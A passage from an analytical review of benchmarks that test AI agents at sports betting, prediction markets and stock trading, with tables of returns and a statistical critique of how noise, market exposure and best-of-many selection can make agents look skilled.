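| KellyBench | Replay of the 2023–24 football season, 120 matchdays | 5 | Human bettors and an older statistical model | −89.6% to −7.9% |
| Prediction Arena (Kalshi) | 12 January to 9 March 2026, 57 days | 6 | Starting capital | −30.8% to −16.0% |
| StockBench | Replay of 3 March to 30 June 2025, 82 trading days | 13 | Buy and hold, +0.4% | −2.8% to +2.5% |
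| LiveTradeBench, stocks | 18 August to 24 October 2025, 50 trading days | 21 | None in the results table | +1.8% to +6.3% |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | Same 50 days | 21 | None in the results table | −57.6% to +20.5% |
| Agent Market Arena | 1 August to 30 September 2025 | 5, each in four agent designs | Buy and hold | −38.7% to +40.8% |

The models date from 2024 to early 2026, and the leading laboratories have since released stronger ones. The returns therefore come from an earlier generation, but the same problems of interpretation apply to newer models.

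### A season of football betting

KellyBench replays a season of the English Premier League. On each matchday, the agent receives the fixtures and the bookmakers' closing odds, the last ones before kick-off. It can bet on either team, on a draw, or on whether the match will have more than 2.5 goals. It writes a forecasting model in Python, using match results since 1993 and player statistics since 2008. After each matchday it gets the results and can update the model. A season takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls.

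Each matchday's reward is the change in the logarithm of the bankroll, so the season's total reward is the logarithm of the ratio of final to starting wealth. Grady and colleagues ran five models through the season five times each.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Average number of bets | Log-loss gap to the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 | 0.016 |
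| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 | 0.080 |

Log loss is the log score with its sign reversed. Every model's probabilities were worse than the market's on the bets it placed, and the last column shows by how much.

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended with nothing. Ranking by average return understates how bad those six were. For example, Gemini's one profitable season partly offsets its bankruptcies. Under the benchmark's own logarithmic reward, a run that ends with nothing scores minus infinity, so GLM-5, Gemini and Kimi would tie for last place.

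The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so the probabilities implied by the odds on a match added up to 105.3%. A bet on a team with a 50% chance of winning would pay about 1.90 times the stake instead of 2.00, so a £100 bet would lose £5 on average. An agent with no edge that staked 1% of its bankroll on each of 115 bets would expect to lose about 5.6% over the season, which is not much less than GPT-5.4's average loss.

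The agents could have avoided most of the margin, so it doesn't excuse their losses. They had to bet on every matchday, but could bet as little as a penny. The starting bankroll was £220 (the published results rescale it to £100,000), so losing a penny on all 120 matchdays would have cost £1.20, or 0.5%. An agent that recognised it had no edge could have bet this way and finished ahead of every model's average. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it couldn't beat the market and switched to penny bets, but only partway through the season.

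### Bad forecasts, bad stakes and broken code

Grady and colleagues conclude that the models lost mainly because their forecasts were worse than the market's, and that poor risk management made the losses larger. The table allows a rough check of both claims. A trader who fully trusted GPT-5.4's forecasts and bet full Kelly stakes at fair odds would have kept e^(−1.84), or 16%, of the bankroll, given a log-loss gap of 0.016 per bet over 115 bets. GPT-5.4 kept 92% on average because its stakes were small.

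Other runs lost money through failures that had little to do with forecasting or finance. In 13 of the 25 runs, the agent failed to use the betting tools correctly at some point, and in eight it declared the season over while matches remained. In one run, Kimi wrote six "final" summaries as its bankroll fell from £67,700 to £15,700. In another, Kimi wrote a correct function for fractional Kelly stakes but never managed to call it. That run ended with an accidental bet of about £114,000, or 98% of the remaining bankroll, on a match between Burnley and Luton.

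Luton also exposed a weakness in the forecasting models. The club had last played in the top division in 1992, so the match data contained no Premier League results for it. In one GLM-5 run, the agent noticed this on the first matchday, realised that its apparent edge on Luton came from the missing data, and stopped betting on the club. It kept betting on matches involving the two other newly promoted teams, for which it had little recent data. In an Opus run, the agent considered its edge on a Burnley match implausible but followed its model anyway. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general method for promoted teams.

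A forecasting benchmark would reveal the bad probabilities for promoted teams, but not the unused staking function, the premature summaries, or whether an agent changes its strategy after losing. Runs that kept adapting lost 11.1% on average, partly adaptive runs lost 49.6%, and runs that never adapted lost 70.0%. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of adapting, because the adaptive runs that Grady and colleagues describe came from GPT-5.4 and Opus, the two strongest models, which may also have done better for other reasons.

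### The expert rubric and the human bettors

Because one season's return depends partly on luck, Grady and colleagues also graded each strategy against a 52-point rubric they wrote with people who had worked at quantitative betting funds. The rubric awards points for features such as fractional Kelly stakes, estimates of team strength that change over time, and corrections for having tested many strategies. Opus scored highest with 26.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 22.3%, GLM-5 with 17.3%, Kimi with 12.7% and Gemini with 8.8%.

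About 8% of the runs that scored 11 to 18 points on the rubric went bankrupt, compared with about 55% of those that scored 5 or fewer. Some of this relationship arises because the rubric gives points for careful staking, which prevents bankruptcy. Outsiders also can't check whether the criteria are reasonable, because the team has published only four of the 45, to keep future models from training on them.

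The best evidence that the rubric measures something useful is that Opus lost less money when it could read the rubric. Its rubric score rose to 55.0%, and its average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%. Seeing the rubric would be expected to raise the score, but not necessarily the returns. Giving Opus more than 30 research papers on betting didn't help, and neither did a different harness, Claude Code. Three runs of one season are too few to establish the size of the gain, but they suggest that Opus could carry out a better strategy than it chose for itself.

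Humans and a simple statistical model provided further comparisons.

| Bettor | Return | Bets |
|---|---|---|
| Person with two years' experience of football models | +5.1% | 39 |
| AI researcher with no betting experience | −4.3% | 140 |
| GPT-5.4, average of five runs | −7.9% | 115 |
| Dixon–Coles, a statistical model from 1997 | −15.4% | 249 |

Each person had a week to build a model. The experienced bettor designed about 260 features, kept fewer than 10, and scored 73.1% on the rubric. But the profit came from only 39 bets, which had a 38% chance of losing money by the bettor's own probabilities. Grady and colleagues write at one point that the Dixon–Coles model beat all the language models, but in their table it beats three of the five and loses to GPT-5.4 and Opus.

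The team acknowledges several limits of the test. It covers a single season of one of the most efficient betting markets in the world. Closing odds can reflect late team news that the agents didn't have. Bookmakers' margins ranged from 2% to 7%, so a benchmark using the best odds would have been easier. The team tested only single-agent harnesses, and several agents together might have done better, but one season with a model like GPT-5.4 already costs about $2,000. The table omits three models tested in an earlier version because they couldn't complete the season reliably. Two of the three Grok 4.20 runs, for example, got stuck in loops and stopped early. Leaving such models out makes the ranking cleaner but hides a failure that would matter to anyone using them.

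### Real money on the weather

Prediction Arena gave each of six models $10,000 of real money to trade on the exchange Kalshi. All six lost money.

| Model | Return by 14 February | Final return | Trades | Settled positions that made money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −4.4% | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% |
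| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% |

The available markets covered seven subjects, including politics, sport and cryptocurrencies, but between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were on the weather. Zhang and colleagues write that their test "functioned largely as a weather-forecasting benchmark". The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how these models would trade on elections or interest rates.

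Zhang and colleagues also conclude that accurate first predictions were the main reason some models did better than others. The last column partly supports this. The two models with the lowest share of winning positions also lost the most, but GLM-4.7 had the third-lowest share and the smallest loss. The share of winning positions is a poor measure of forecasting because it doesn't account for the price paid. A trader who buys at 90 cents has to win more than 90% of the time to profit, while one who buys at 20 cents has to win just over 20% of the time.

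It also ignores the size of each position. Grok 4.20 won more than half of its settled positions and was up 15.5% in early February, but finished with a loss of $2,001. One position outside the weather markets accounted for $928 of that loss.

The same models also traded on Polymarket with real money from 9 February to 9 March, this time choosing their own markets. They lost 1.1% on average, which Zhang and colleagues compare with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same dates. The Kalshi figure is hard to reconcile with their other results, which show the Kalshi accounts down 13.8% on average on 14 February and 24.0% at the end, a loss of about 12% between those dates. If the accounts lost 22.6% from 9 February, they had lost almost nothing before then and lost about 12% in the next five days.

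The six models also traded less on Polymarket, making 481 trades in total. Grok 4.1 Fast made none, which gave it the best return of the six. The smaller losses may therefore mean that the models had less money at risk, not that they traded better when they could choose their markets. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate better market selection from more favourable prices.

### StockBench and the buy-and-hold investor

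StockBench gave 13 models $100,000 each to trade 20 stocks from the Dow Jones index, with one decision a day and no trading costs. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times and compared the average results with those from buying equal amounts of all 20 stocks on the first day and holding them.

| | Return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | +2.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, standard version | +2.4% | 11.2% |
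| Kimi-K2 | +1.9% | 11.8% |
| Buy and hold | +0.4% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | +0.3% | 13.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −2.8% | 14.4% |

Their abstract says that most models struggled to beat buy and hold. In the full results, eight of the 13 models had a higher return than buy and hold, and all 13 had a smaller drawdown. However, the leads in return are small compared with the variation between runs of the same model. Kimi-K2 finished 1.5 percentage points ahead of buy and hold, but its returns had a standard deviation of 1.7 points from run to run. For GPT-OSS-120B the standard deviation was 3.9 points, and its average return on the 20 stocks is listed as −0.4%, −0.9% and −1.2% in three different tables. Trading costs would also have reduced the models' returns more than those of a portfolio that traded only once.

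The smaller drawdowns may not come from skill either, because the models started in cash and could keep some of it, while the comparison portfolio was fully invested from the first day. A buy-and-hold investor with 10% in cash would have had a drawdown of about 13.7%, smaller than those of seven of the 13 models.

Results also depended on the period. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on a falling market (January to April 2025) and a rising one (May to August). Every model trailed buy and hold in the falling market and beat it in the rising one, and GPT-OSS-120B moved from last place to first. Holding extra cash would normally produce the opposite pattern, helping when prices fall and hurting when they rise. The models may have sold after prices had dropped and missed part of the recovery, but the published results don't show when they traded.

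### Is it the agent or the model?

The Agent Market Arena varied both the model and the software around it. Qian and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, in four agent designs. InvestorAgent is a single agent with a memory of past trades. TradeAgent has several specialised analysts who debate, HedgeFundAgent has characters based on famous investors, and DeepFundAgent combines analysts' reports with a record of its own portfolio. Each combination of model and design made one decision a day for each asset.

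Qian and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently beat buy and hold and that agent design mattered more than the model, but their results table supports neither claim well. The two columns on the right, which exclude HedgeFundAgent, show the gap in percentage points between the best and worst average return, with results grouped by agent design and by model.

| Asset | Buy and hold | Combinations that beat it, out of 20 | Gap between designs | Gap between models |
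|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.9% | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | 16 | 9 | 11 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Ether | +18.6% | 5 | 12 | 7 |

Only 23 of the 80 results beat buy and hold, and 16 of those were on BioMarin, the one asset that fell. The five that did so on Ether all came from HedgeFundAgent. On each of the four assets, its return was the same to two decimal places with every model. Qian and colleagues attribute this stability to how it combines the opinions of many sub-agents. But that would require five different models to make the same decisions almost every day for two months. It seems more likely that the model's output had no effect on the trades, or that one set of results appears five times.

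Including HedgeFundAgent makes the choice of model look less important than it was. Without it, the model mattered more than the agent's design on BioMarin and Bitcoin, and less on Tesla and Ether.

The scoring may also have penalised agents for holding a position. Qian and colleagues describe "hold" as keeping the current position, but their formula multiplies the day's price change by 1 for "buy", −1 for "sell" and 0 for "hold". If the software follows the formula, an agent that bought Tesla on the first day and then answered "hold" for two months would get credit for only one day's return. This may partly explain why no combination matched Tesla's 46.9% gain.

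### Comparing LiveTradeBench with a chat leaderboard

LiveTradeBench includes the most models, so it is the most useful of these tests for comparing rankings. Each of its 21 models divided one account between cash and 15 US stocks, and another between the two sides of ten Polymarket contracts. All 21 made money on stocks, but only four did on Polymarket, led by Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a gain of 20.5%.

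Yu and colleagues compared the models' trading returns with their scores on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. They used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.054 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket. They conclude that strong general ability does not imply strong trading.

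The table lists these figures alongside others calculated from the published results of the same tests. The last column shows how often two unrelated rankings of that many models would correlate at least this strongly in either direction.

| Rankings compared | Models | Rank correlation | How often by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena score and stock return | 21 | 0.05 | 82% |
| LMArena score and Polymarket return | 21 | −0.38 | 9% |
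| Stock return and Polymarket return | 21 | 0.17 | 46% |
| KellyBench log loss and return | 5 | 0.97 | 3% |
| KellyBench rubric score and return | 5 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Prediction Arena winning share and return | 6 | 0.66 | 18% |

Neither LMArena correlation is clearly different from zero. For stocks, the 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to +0.48, so the data are compatible with a moderate negative or positive correlation. The effective sample size is also smaller than 21, since several models come from the same families and probably trade alike.

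The models' rankings on stocks and on Polymarket were nearly unrelated, even though the same models traded in both markets with the same harness over the same 50 days. OpenAI's o3, for example, came second on stocks and second from last on Polymarket. Either trading well in one market has little to do with trading well in the other, or luck largely determined both rankings. In either case, a chat leaderboard could hardly have predicted both rankings well.

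Noise in a trading test limits how strongly its results can correlate with anything else. If two repetitions of a test correlate at 0.17, even a perfect measure of the underlying skill would correlate with either of them at only √0.17, or 0.41. With 21 models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.43 to be statistically significant. Stocks and Polymarket aren't true repetitions of one test, so 0.17 is only a rough guide, but a study of this size could easily miss a real relationship. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 80% of the time would take nearly 90 models.

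Yu and colleagues offer separate evidence that the models weren't guessing. They recalculated returns using each day's portfolio from several days earlier. If the choices contained no timely information, the delay should make no difference. A two-day delay improved stock returns by 0.03%, while longer delays reduced them. On Polymarket, delays reduced returns by about 2%. The stock result is weak evidence because, in the formula they give, a longer delay also leaves fewer days in the return, which lowers the total in a rising market even for an agent that picks stocks at random. Polymarket returns were mostly negative, so counting fewer days would tend to raise them. The drop there is therefore better evidence that the models were reacting to news.

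### Do forecasting scores predict returns?

LMArena doesn't test forecasting, so even a reliable result from it wouldn't show whether forecasting and trading benchmarks rank models differently. KellyBench comes closer. Its models finished in order of their log loss, apart from GPT-5.4 and Opus, which tied on log loss. This supports the case for forecasting tests, because log loss takes less compute to measure than a season of betting and gave the same ranking.

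However, the log loss covers only the bets each model chose to place, and it depends on the same match results as the profit, so it isn't independent evidence. A model whose favoured teams were unlucky would do badly on both. The models also bet on different matches, so the scores partly reflect which matches they chose. It would have been fairer to ask all five models for a probability on every match.

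Prophet Arena uses the same events for static scores and trading returns. To calculate a return, it spends $1 on every market. It buys "yes" if the ratio of the model's probability to the price is at least as high for "yes" as for "no", and otherwise it buys "no". *LLM-as-a-Prophet* calls the mean payout the average return, so a value of 1 means breaking even.

A small difference between forecasts can produce a large difference in this measure. Suppose "yes" costs 10 cents and "no" costs 90 cents, and one model gives the event an 8% chance while another gives it 12%.

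| | Model says 8% | Model says 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Contract bought with $1 | 1.11 of "no" | 10 of "yes" |
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.846 | 0.774 |
| Payout if the event happens | $0 | $10 |
| Brier score if it doesn't happen | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Payout if it doesn't happen | $1.11 | $0 |

The Brier scores differ by at most 0.072, but the payouts can differ by $10. A few successful long shots could decide the ranking by average return while hardly changing the ranking by Brier score. The rule also requires a bet every time, so a model that copied the price of "yes" exactly would always buy "yes" despite having no edge.

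This return scores each forecast separately, because the stake is always $1 and no bet affects the next. If a model ranks differently on Brier score and average return, the difference comes from luck and from which forecasts each score weights most heavily, not from how well the model manages an account.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), which describes the 14-billion-parameter forecasting model discussed earlier, gives a clearer example of a mismatch between accuracy and profit. None of the individual models it tested had a better Brier score than Polymarket's prices, but all of them made money in simulated trades. However, the simulation bought one share at the last quoted price and added only one cent for fees and slippage. Zhang and colleagues, whose models lost real money, report that the gap between buying and selling prices in prediction markets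 is often 2 to 5 cents.

These results don't establish that forecasting tests and trading tests rank models differently. The LiveTradeBench comparison fails to show agreement, which is weaker than showing a difference, and KellyBench suggests agreement, but among only five models. To show a difference, researchers would need to show that each ranking is repeatable and that the two still disagree. They could ask several dozen models for probabilities on a fixed set of markets, let the same models trade those markets, and repeat this over separate periods. If returns in one period predicted returns in the next better than forecasting scores did, the trading test would be measuring a lasting ability that the forecasting scores didn't capture.

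## How much a trading return says about skill

A trading return combines skill, luck and market exposure (the part that comes from holding the market or a common style of stock). Over a few months, luck and exposure can easily outweigh skill. A leaderboard of returns would then mostly rank models by how much stock they held and how lucky they were, and the money would be better spent on a forecasting test.

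### How long a track record has to be

Suppose an agent's daily returns have a standard deviation of σ. Over n days its average return has a standard error of σ/√n, so its daily Sharpe ratio, which divides the average by σ, has a standard error of about 1/√n. The yearly ratio is √252 times larger, and so is its standard error. If the test lasts T years, n is 252T, and the standard error of the yearly ratio is

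√252 / √(252T) = 1/√T.

| Length of test | Standard error | Width of 95% interval | True Sharpe ratio needed to expect two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 trading days (LiveTradeBench) | 2.2 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| 82 trading days (StockBench) | 1.8 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 4 years | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 16 years | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1 over one year could have a true ratio anywhere from about −1 to 3. Wang resampled the daily returns of 26 runs on the stock-trading benchmark rta-bench-1 and found a similar range, with a median interval for the Sharpe ratio 3.9 wide.

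An agent with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, roughly the long-run figure for the US stock market, would need 16 years of returns for that ratio to be two standard errors above zero. Even then, about half of such agents would fall short of the threshold through bad luck. For an 80% chance of passing, the test would have to last about 31 years. Ignoring this kind of calculation is one of five common errors analysts make with the Sharpe ratio, according to López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026).

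Recording returns every minute instead of every day wouldn't help, because the formula depends only on the length of the test. The formula also assumes that one day's return doesn't help predict the next. In *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, Lo (2002) derived the standard error under several assumptions and warned that analysts can't generally convert a monthly ratio to a yearly one by multiplying by √12. If gains tend to follow gains, for example, the yearly figure will be too high.

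Comparing two models over the same days removes some of the noise, because both face the same market. But suppose one model earns an average of 3 percentage points a year more than the other, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 6 points. The ratio of the average to the standard deviation is then 0.5, so it would again take 16 years of returns to tell the models apart.

### The same calculation for forecasts

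Suppose two models answer 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions, and one always says 55% while the other says 45%. On each question, the model that leaned toward the correct answer gets a Brier score of 0.2025 and the other gets 0.3025, a difference of 0.10. The average difference between the two models has a standard error of 0.10/√1,000, or about 0.003, so two standard errors is just over 0.006. If the true probability is 55%, the expected gap is 0.01, which a single set of ForecastBench questions would be large enough to detect if the questions were independent.

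Real questions are not independent. If they came in 100 groups of ten, and the score differences within a group had a correlation of 0.5, then 1,000 questions would give about as much information as 180 independent ones. The gap would then have to be about 0.015, which is still small enough for a benchmark to detect real differences between models.

A trading return can be as strong evidence of skill as a Brier score if it comes from enough independent bets. If a trader buys one contract in each of 1,000 independent markets at 50 cents, and each contract has a 55% chance of paying a dollar, her expected profit is 5 cents per contract with a standard deviation of about 50 cents. Over all 1,000 contracts, that puts her expected profit 3.2 standard errors above zero, the same as in the Brier comparison. A stock portfolio provides weaker evidence because its holdings mostly rise and fall together,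 so a year contains few independent bets. The objection about noise therefore applies most strongly to stock and cryptocurrency accounts. Betting tests could avoid much of this problem, but most would need more bets than they now have. GPT-5.4, for example, placed an average of only 115 bets in a season of KellyBench.

### Six models in three markets

Wang designed rta-bench-1 to find out where agents' returns come from. It replays three periods of the US stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and a rising market from January to November 2026. An agent starts with $100,000 and can hold shares in up to ten of 56 large companies, without borrowing or betting that prices will fall. It chooses its trades after every fifth market close, and its orders fill at the next morning's open, with trading costs included. The prompt describes the state of the market, the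 agent's portfolio, and each stock's recent prices and news.

Six models from four developers made 91 runs. In 48 of them, the benchmark hid company names and dates to limit the models' use of memorized information. The table gives the average returns of those 48 runs.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +25.4% | +0.4% | +8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.9% | −3.7% | +7.8% |
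| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +16.9% | −5.3% | +7.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +13.7% | −8.4% | +6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +7.4% | +1.4% | +2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +10.6% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
| All 56 stocks, equal amounts | +40.1% | −12.4% | +11.4% |
| Trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |

All six models beat the market by at least ten percentage points in 2022 and trailed it in 2026, so the result of a benchmark covering only one of those years would have depended on the year. This is mainly because the agents kept much of their money in cash, with an average of 44% in stocks in 2022 and 57% in 2026. They were also bad at choosing when to hold cash. In 2020, their average share in stocks fell from 69% at the market's peak in February to 14% at its low in March. By the end of June the market had largely recovered, but the agents had raised their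 share to only 42%.

The 2020 column also makes anyone who bought stocks from the list look more successful than they should, because the 56 companies are today's largest. An investor in 2020 couldn't have known which companies those would be.

Two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart. GPT-5.6 Luna returned 1.5% in 2026 and 16.1% when Wang repeated the run with the same seed and slightly updated code. On a leaderboard with one run per model, it could have ranked first or near the bottom, depending on which run was used.

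### Separating exposure from stock picking

To separate exposure from skill, Wang fitted this equation to each run's daily returns:

agent − bills = α + b₁(market − bills) + b₂(small − market) + b₃(growth − market) + b₄(winners − losers) + error.

"Bills" is the return on Treasury bills, "market" is the S&P 500, "small" is small companies and "growth" is the Nasdaq 100. "Winners" and "losers" are the best and worst thirds of the 56 stocks, ranked by their returns from six months to one month earlier. The regression finds the four exposures, b₁ to b₄, that best reproduce the agent's returns. Alpha (α) is the average return that these exposures don't explain.

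Suppose that over a year the market beats Treasury bills by 10 percentage points and growth stocks beat the market by 5. An agent with a market exposure of 0.6 and a growth exposure of −0.2 should beat bills by 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 5 points. If it beat them by only 4, its alpha is −1 percentage point.

None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This is weak evidence about the skill in any single run, because the typical standard error was 7.2% a year, so only an alpha of about 14% or more would have been significant. Very few professional funds achieve that. The average alpha over all runs is more informative: it was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%, so any positive average edge is probably very small. The interval may be somewhat too narrow, though, because all the runs come from only three market periods.

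In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return. This share is calculated from the absolute values of the exposure and alpha contributions. If exposure added 6 points and alpha subtracted 2, exposure would account for 6/8, or 75%, although the agent earned only 4 points. *From Knowing to Doing* also attributes most of its agents' returns on Chinese stocks to market and style exposure.

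A simpler remedy is to compare each agent with a mix of an index fund and Treasury bills that has the same market exposure. But an agent can beat this mix because of its investment style rather than its skill. In 2022, Sonnet had a market exposure of 0.55 and gained 0.4%, while a matching mix would have lost nearly 10%. Yet Sonnet's alpha was −0.5%. The regression attributes the difference to Sonnet's other exposures, probably mainly to holding few growth stocks, which fell much further than the market that year.

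Avoiding growth stocks in 2022 may have been a good decision that the regression unfairly leaves out of alpha, and no regression on a single year can rule this out. But most agents also avoided them in 2026, when doing so earned little, which suggests a habit more than a forecast. The regression also assumes that exposures stay constant throughout a period, so if an agent moves in and out of the market, gains or losses from its timing can end up in alpha. The poor timing in 2020 may therefore explain some of that year's negative alphas, which averaged −8.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and −9.2% for Gemini.

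### Comparing each trade with a random one

A run contains only one yearly return but often more than a hundred trades, so scoring the trades separately gives more data. For each purchase, rta-bench-1 measures how much the stock beat the S&P 500 over the next five trading days. For a sale it reverses the sign, so that selling a stock before it falls behind the market counts as a success. It then replaces the stock with a random one from the same sector, keeping the day and direction of the trade, and repeats this 1,000 times. If an agent buys a bank stock that beats the market by 1% in a week when most bank stocks beat it by 1.5%, the purchase scores worse than most of the random replacements.

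On average, an agent with no skill should land at the 50th percentile of its random versions, and the 91 runs averaged the 54th. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, while chance alone would produce four or five at each end. A similar comparison for whole portfolios kept the agents' daily weights but swapped the stocks, and the agents averaged the 48th percentile. The stocks they sold beat the S&P 500 by 0.32% over the next five days, so the agents tended to sell too early.

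Across all 9,101 trades, the average result was −0.10%, with an interval from −0.30% to +0.09%. The upper end, 0.09% every five days, adds up to about 4.5% a year for a fully invested account, so the test rules out a large edge in picking stocks but not a modest one.

Scoring trades one at a time also leaves out much of what a sequential test should measure. The random versions of each trade keep the agent's timing and sector, so the score doesn't measure those choices, and it ignores how much the agent traded. An agent that sells a stock to reduce an oversized position gets a bad score if the stock then rises, even if the sale was sensible. The method tests stock picking well, but it can't replace measures of the whole account, such as drawdown.

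Wang tested small and mid-size models without tools or long-term memory, using one general prompt that gave them public information and no strategy. The results are good evidence against expecting an edge from this kind of agent. They are much weaker evidence about the largest models, or about agents with their own data or tested signals. The title *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* is therefore too broad for the experiment.

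### More runs of the same market

Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise that comes from the model. An average gap of 5.2 points between two runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and the average of ten runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. But all ten runs would trade the same market, so they wouldn't show how the model does in a different one.

In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) repeated runs with newer models. Their agents built statistical models to predict futures returns from data without dates or asset names. Four Claude models each ran five times on each of ten prompts. On seven of the prompts, the choice of Claude model explained less than half of the variation in accuracy. Bencsik and colleagues calculate that a comparison needs 17 agents per group for an 80% chance of detecting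 a gap of one standard deviation.

In a second experiment, agents also staked a virtual $10 on their predictions over four rounds, each covering about a year of data. Payouts depended on how accurate and original the predictions were. To separate forecasting from staking, Bencsik and colleagues calculated what each agent would have earned if it had staked its whole balance every round, split equally between its models. The difference between this and its actual return is the effect of its staking. Claude Opus 5.5 returned 20.2%, and the table breaks down its lead in percentage points.

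| Compared with | Total lead | From predictions | From missed rounds | From staking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (returned 2.2%) | 18.1 | 12.6 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 (returned 11.1%) | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The final return alone would not have shown these differences. Half of the 16 GPT-5.6 Sol agents never staked anything, so their returns were zero. A forecasting test would have captured most of Opus's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol but only about a third of its lead over Kimi. Opus's lead over Kimi was smaller, and it was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. No agent beat the team's own benchmark model. The team also runs the platform, and the payouts leave out trading costs.

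Repeated runs of one model can also be so similar that they add little information. When Opus agents had full freedom, their daily results had a correlation of 0.81 with one another, so eight agents gave only about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

Eight agents in the experiment reversed their predictions because a practice year had contradicted the earlier data. The four scored rounds then followed the earlier pattern, and 24 of the 25 reversed stakes lost money, compared with 16 of the other 714. If the scored rounds had resembled the practice year, the reversals would have made money. Running more agents on the same four rounds would make the loss look more certain but would not show how often reversing is a mistake.

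### Picking the best of many results

Repeated runs can make the problem worse if researchers publish the best one. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team that tries four prompts with three memory settings and runs each of the 12 configurations five times, for a total of 60 runs. Suppose that no configuration has any skill, the runs are independent, and each lasts a year, so that its Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 1. The best of 12 runs will then have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6 on average, and the best of 60 about 2.3. The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for this by comparing the winner with the best result expected from the same number of unskilled attempts. Runs that share a model and a market are usually correlated, which makes the effect smaller and the right correction harder to calculate.

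Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 papers on language models in trading and found none that applied such a correction. One of the systems, FinMem, used the risk setting that had the highest return in the test period. Its developers repeated their trials five times, but repetition doesn't correct for choosing the setting using the test results.

The review checks each paper for six kinds of information. Some checks don't apply to the few papers that describe market simulators or proposed designs.

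| What a paper should report | Papers it applies to | Fully reported | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When information became available and when trades filled | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether the model's training data could cover the test period | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How the assets were chosen | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| How the final configuration was chosen, and how much repeated runs varied | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
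| Separate results for at least two market periods | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Four papers met the last standard according to the review's text, and six according to its table. Either way, most of the papers can't show that their results hold in more than one kind of market. Of ten papers that used real prices and gave full dates, eight ran no continuous test of a year or longer, so by the formula above their Sharpe ratios have standard errors above 1.

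These counts describe only what the papers report, and a team may have handled a problem properly without mentioning it. Xu and colleagues also chose the papers to illustrate different designs, so the proportions don't carry over to the whole field. But readers can't assume that unreported checks were done, and those checks cover most of the ways a return can look better than it is.

### Scoring the process

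If returns are too noisy to measure skill, an evaluator can instead score how an agent reaches its decisions. *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) does this with five scores calculated from a detailed log of each decision.

| Score | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Trades agree with the agent's signals, and a separate language model judges that the portfolio follows from the written analysis |
| Acuity | Proposed trades follow price momentum, earnings surprises and news sentiment more than volatility and a short-term price indicator |
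| Composure | The agent doesn't trade much more when prices become volatile, and its strategy stays consistent |
| Discipline | Proposals respect the account's limits before software corrects them |
| Reliability | The agent completes its decisions in a form the software can read |

Each of the five scores becomes a percentile among the agents tested, and the overall score is the average of those percentiles. Qu and Chen ran five models for a year from June 2025, with a decision every two weeks and $1 million in each account. Each model ran both as a committee of six specialised agents that followed fixed steps and as a single agent that chose its own steps. All but one of the results are averages over five runs.

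| Model and design | Overall process score | Sharpe ratio | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, committee | 72.9 | 2.99 | 28.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, committee | 71.0 | 3.21 | 23.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, committee | 67.4 | 2.62 | 22.5% |
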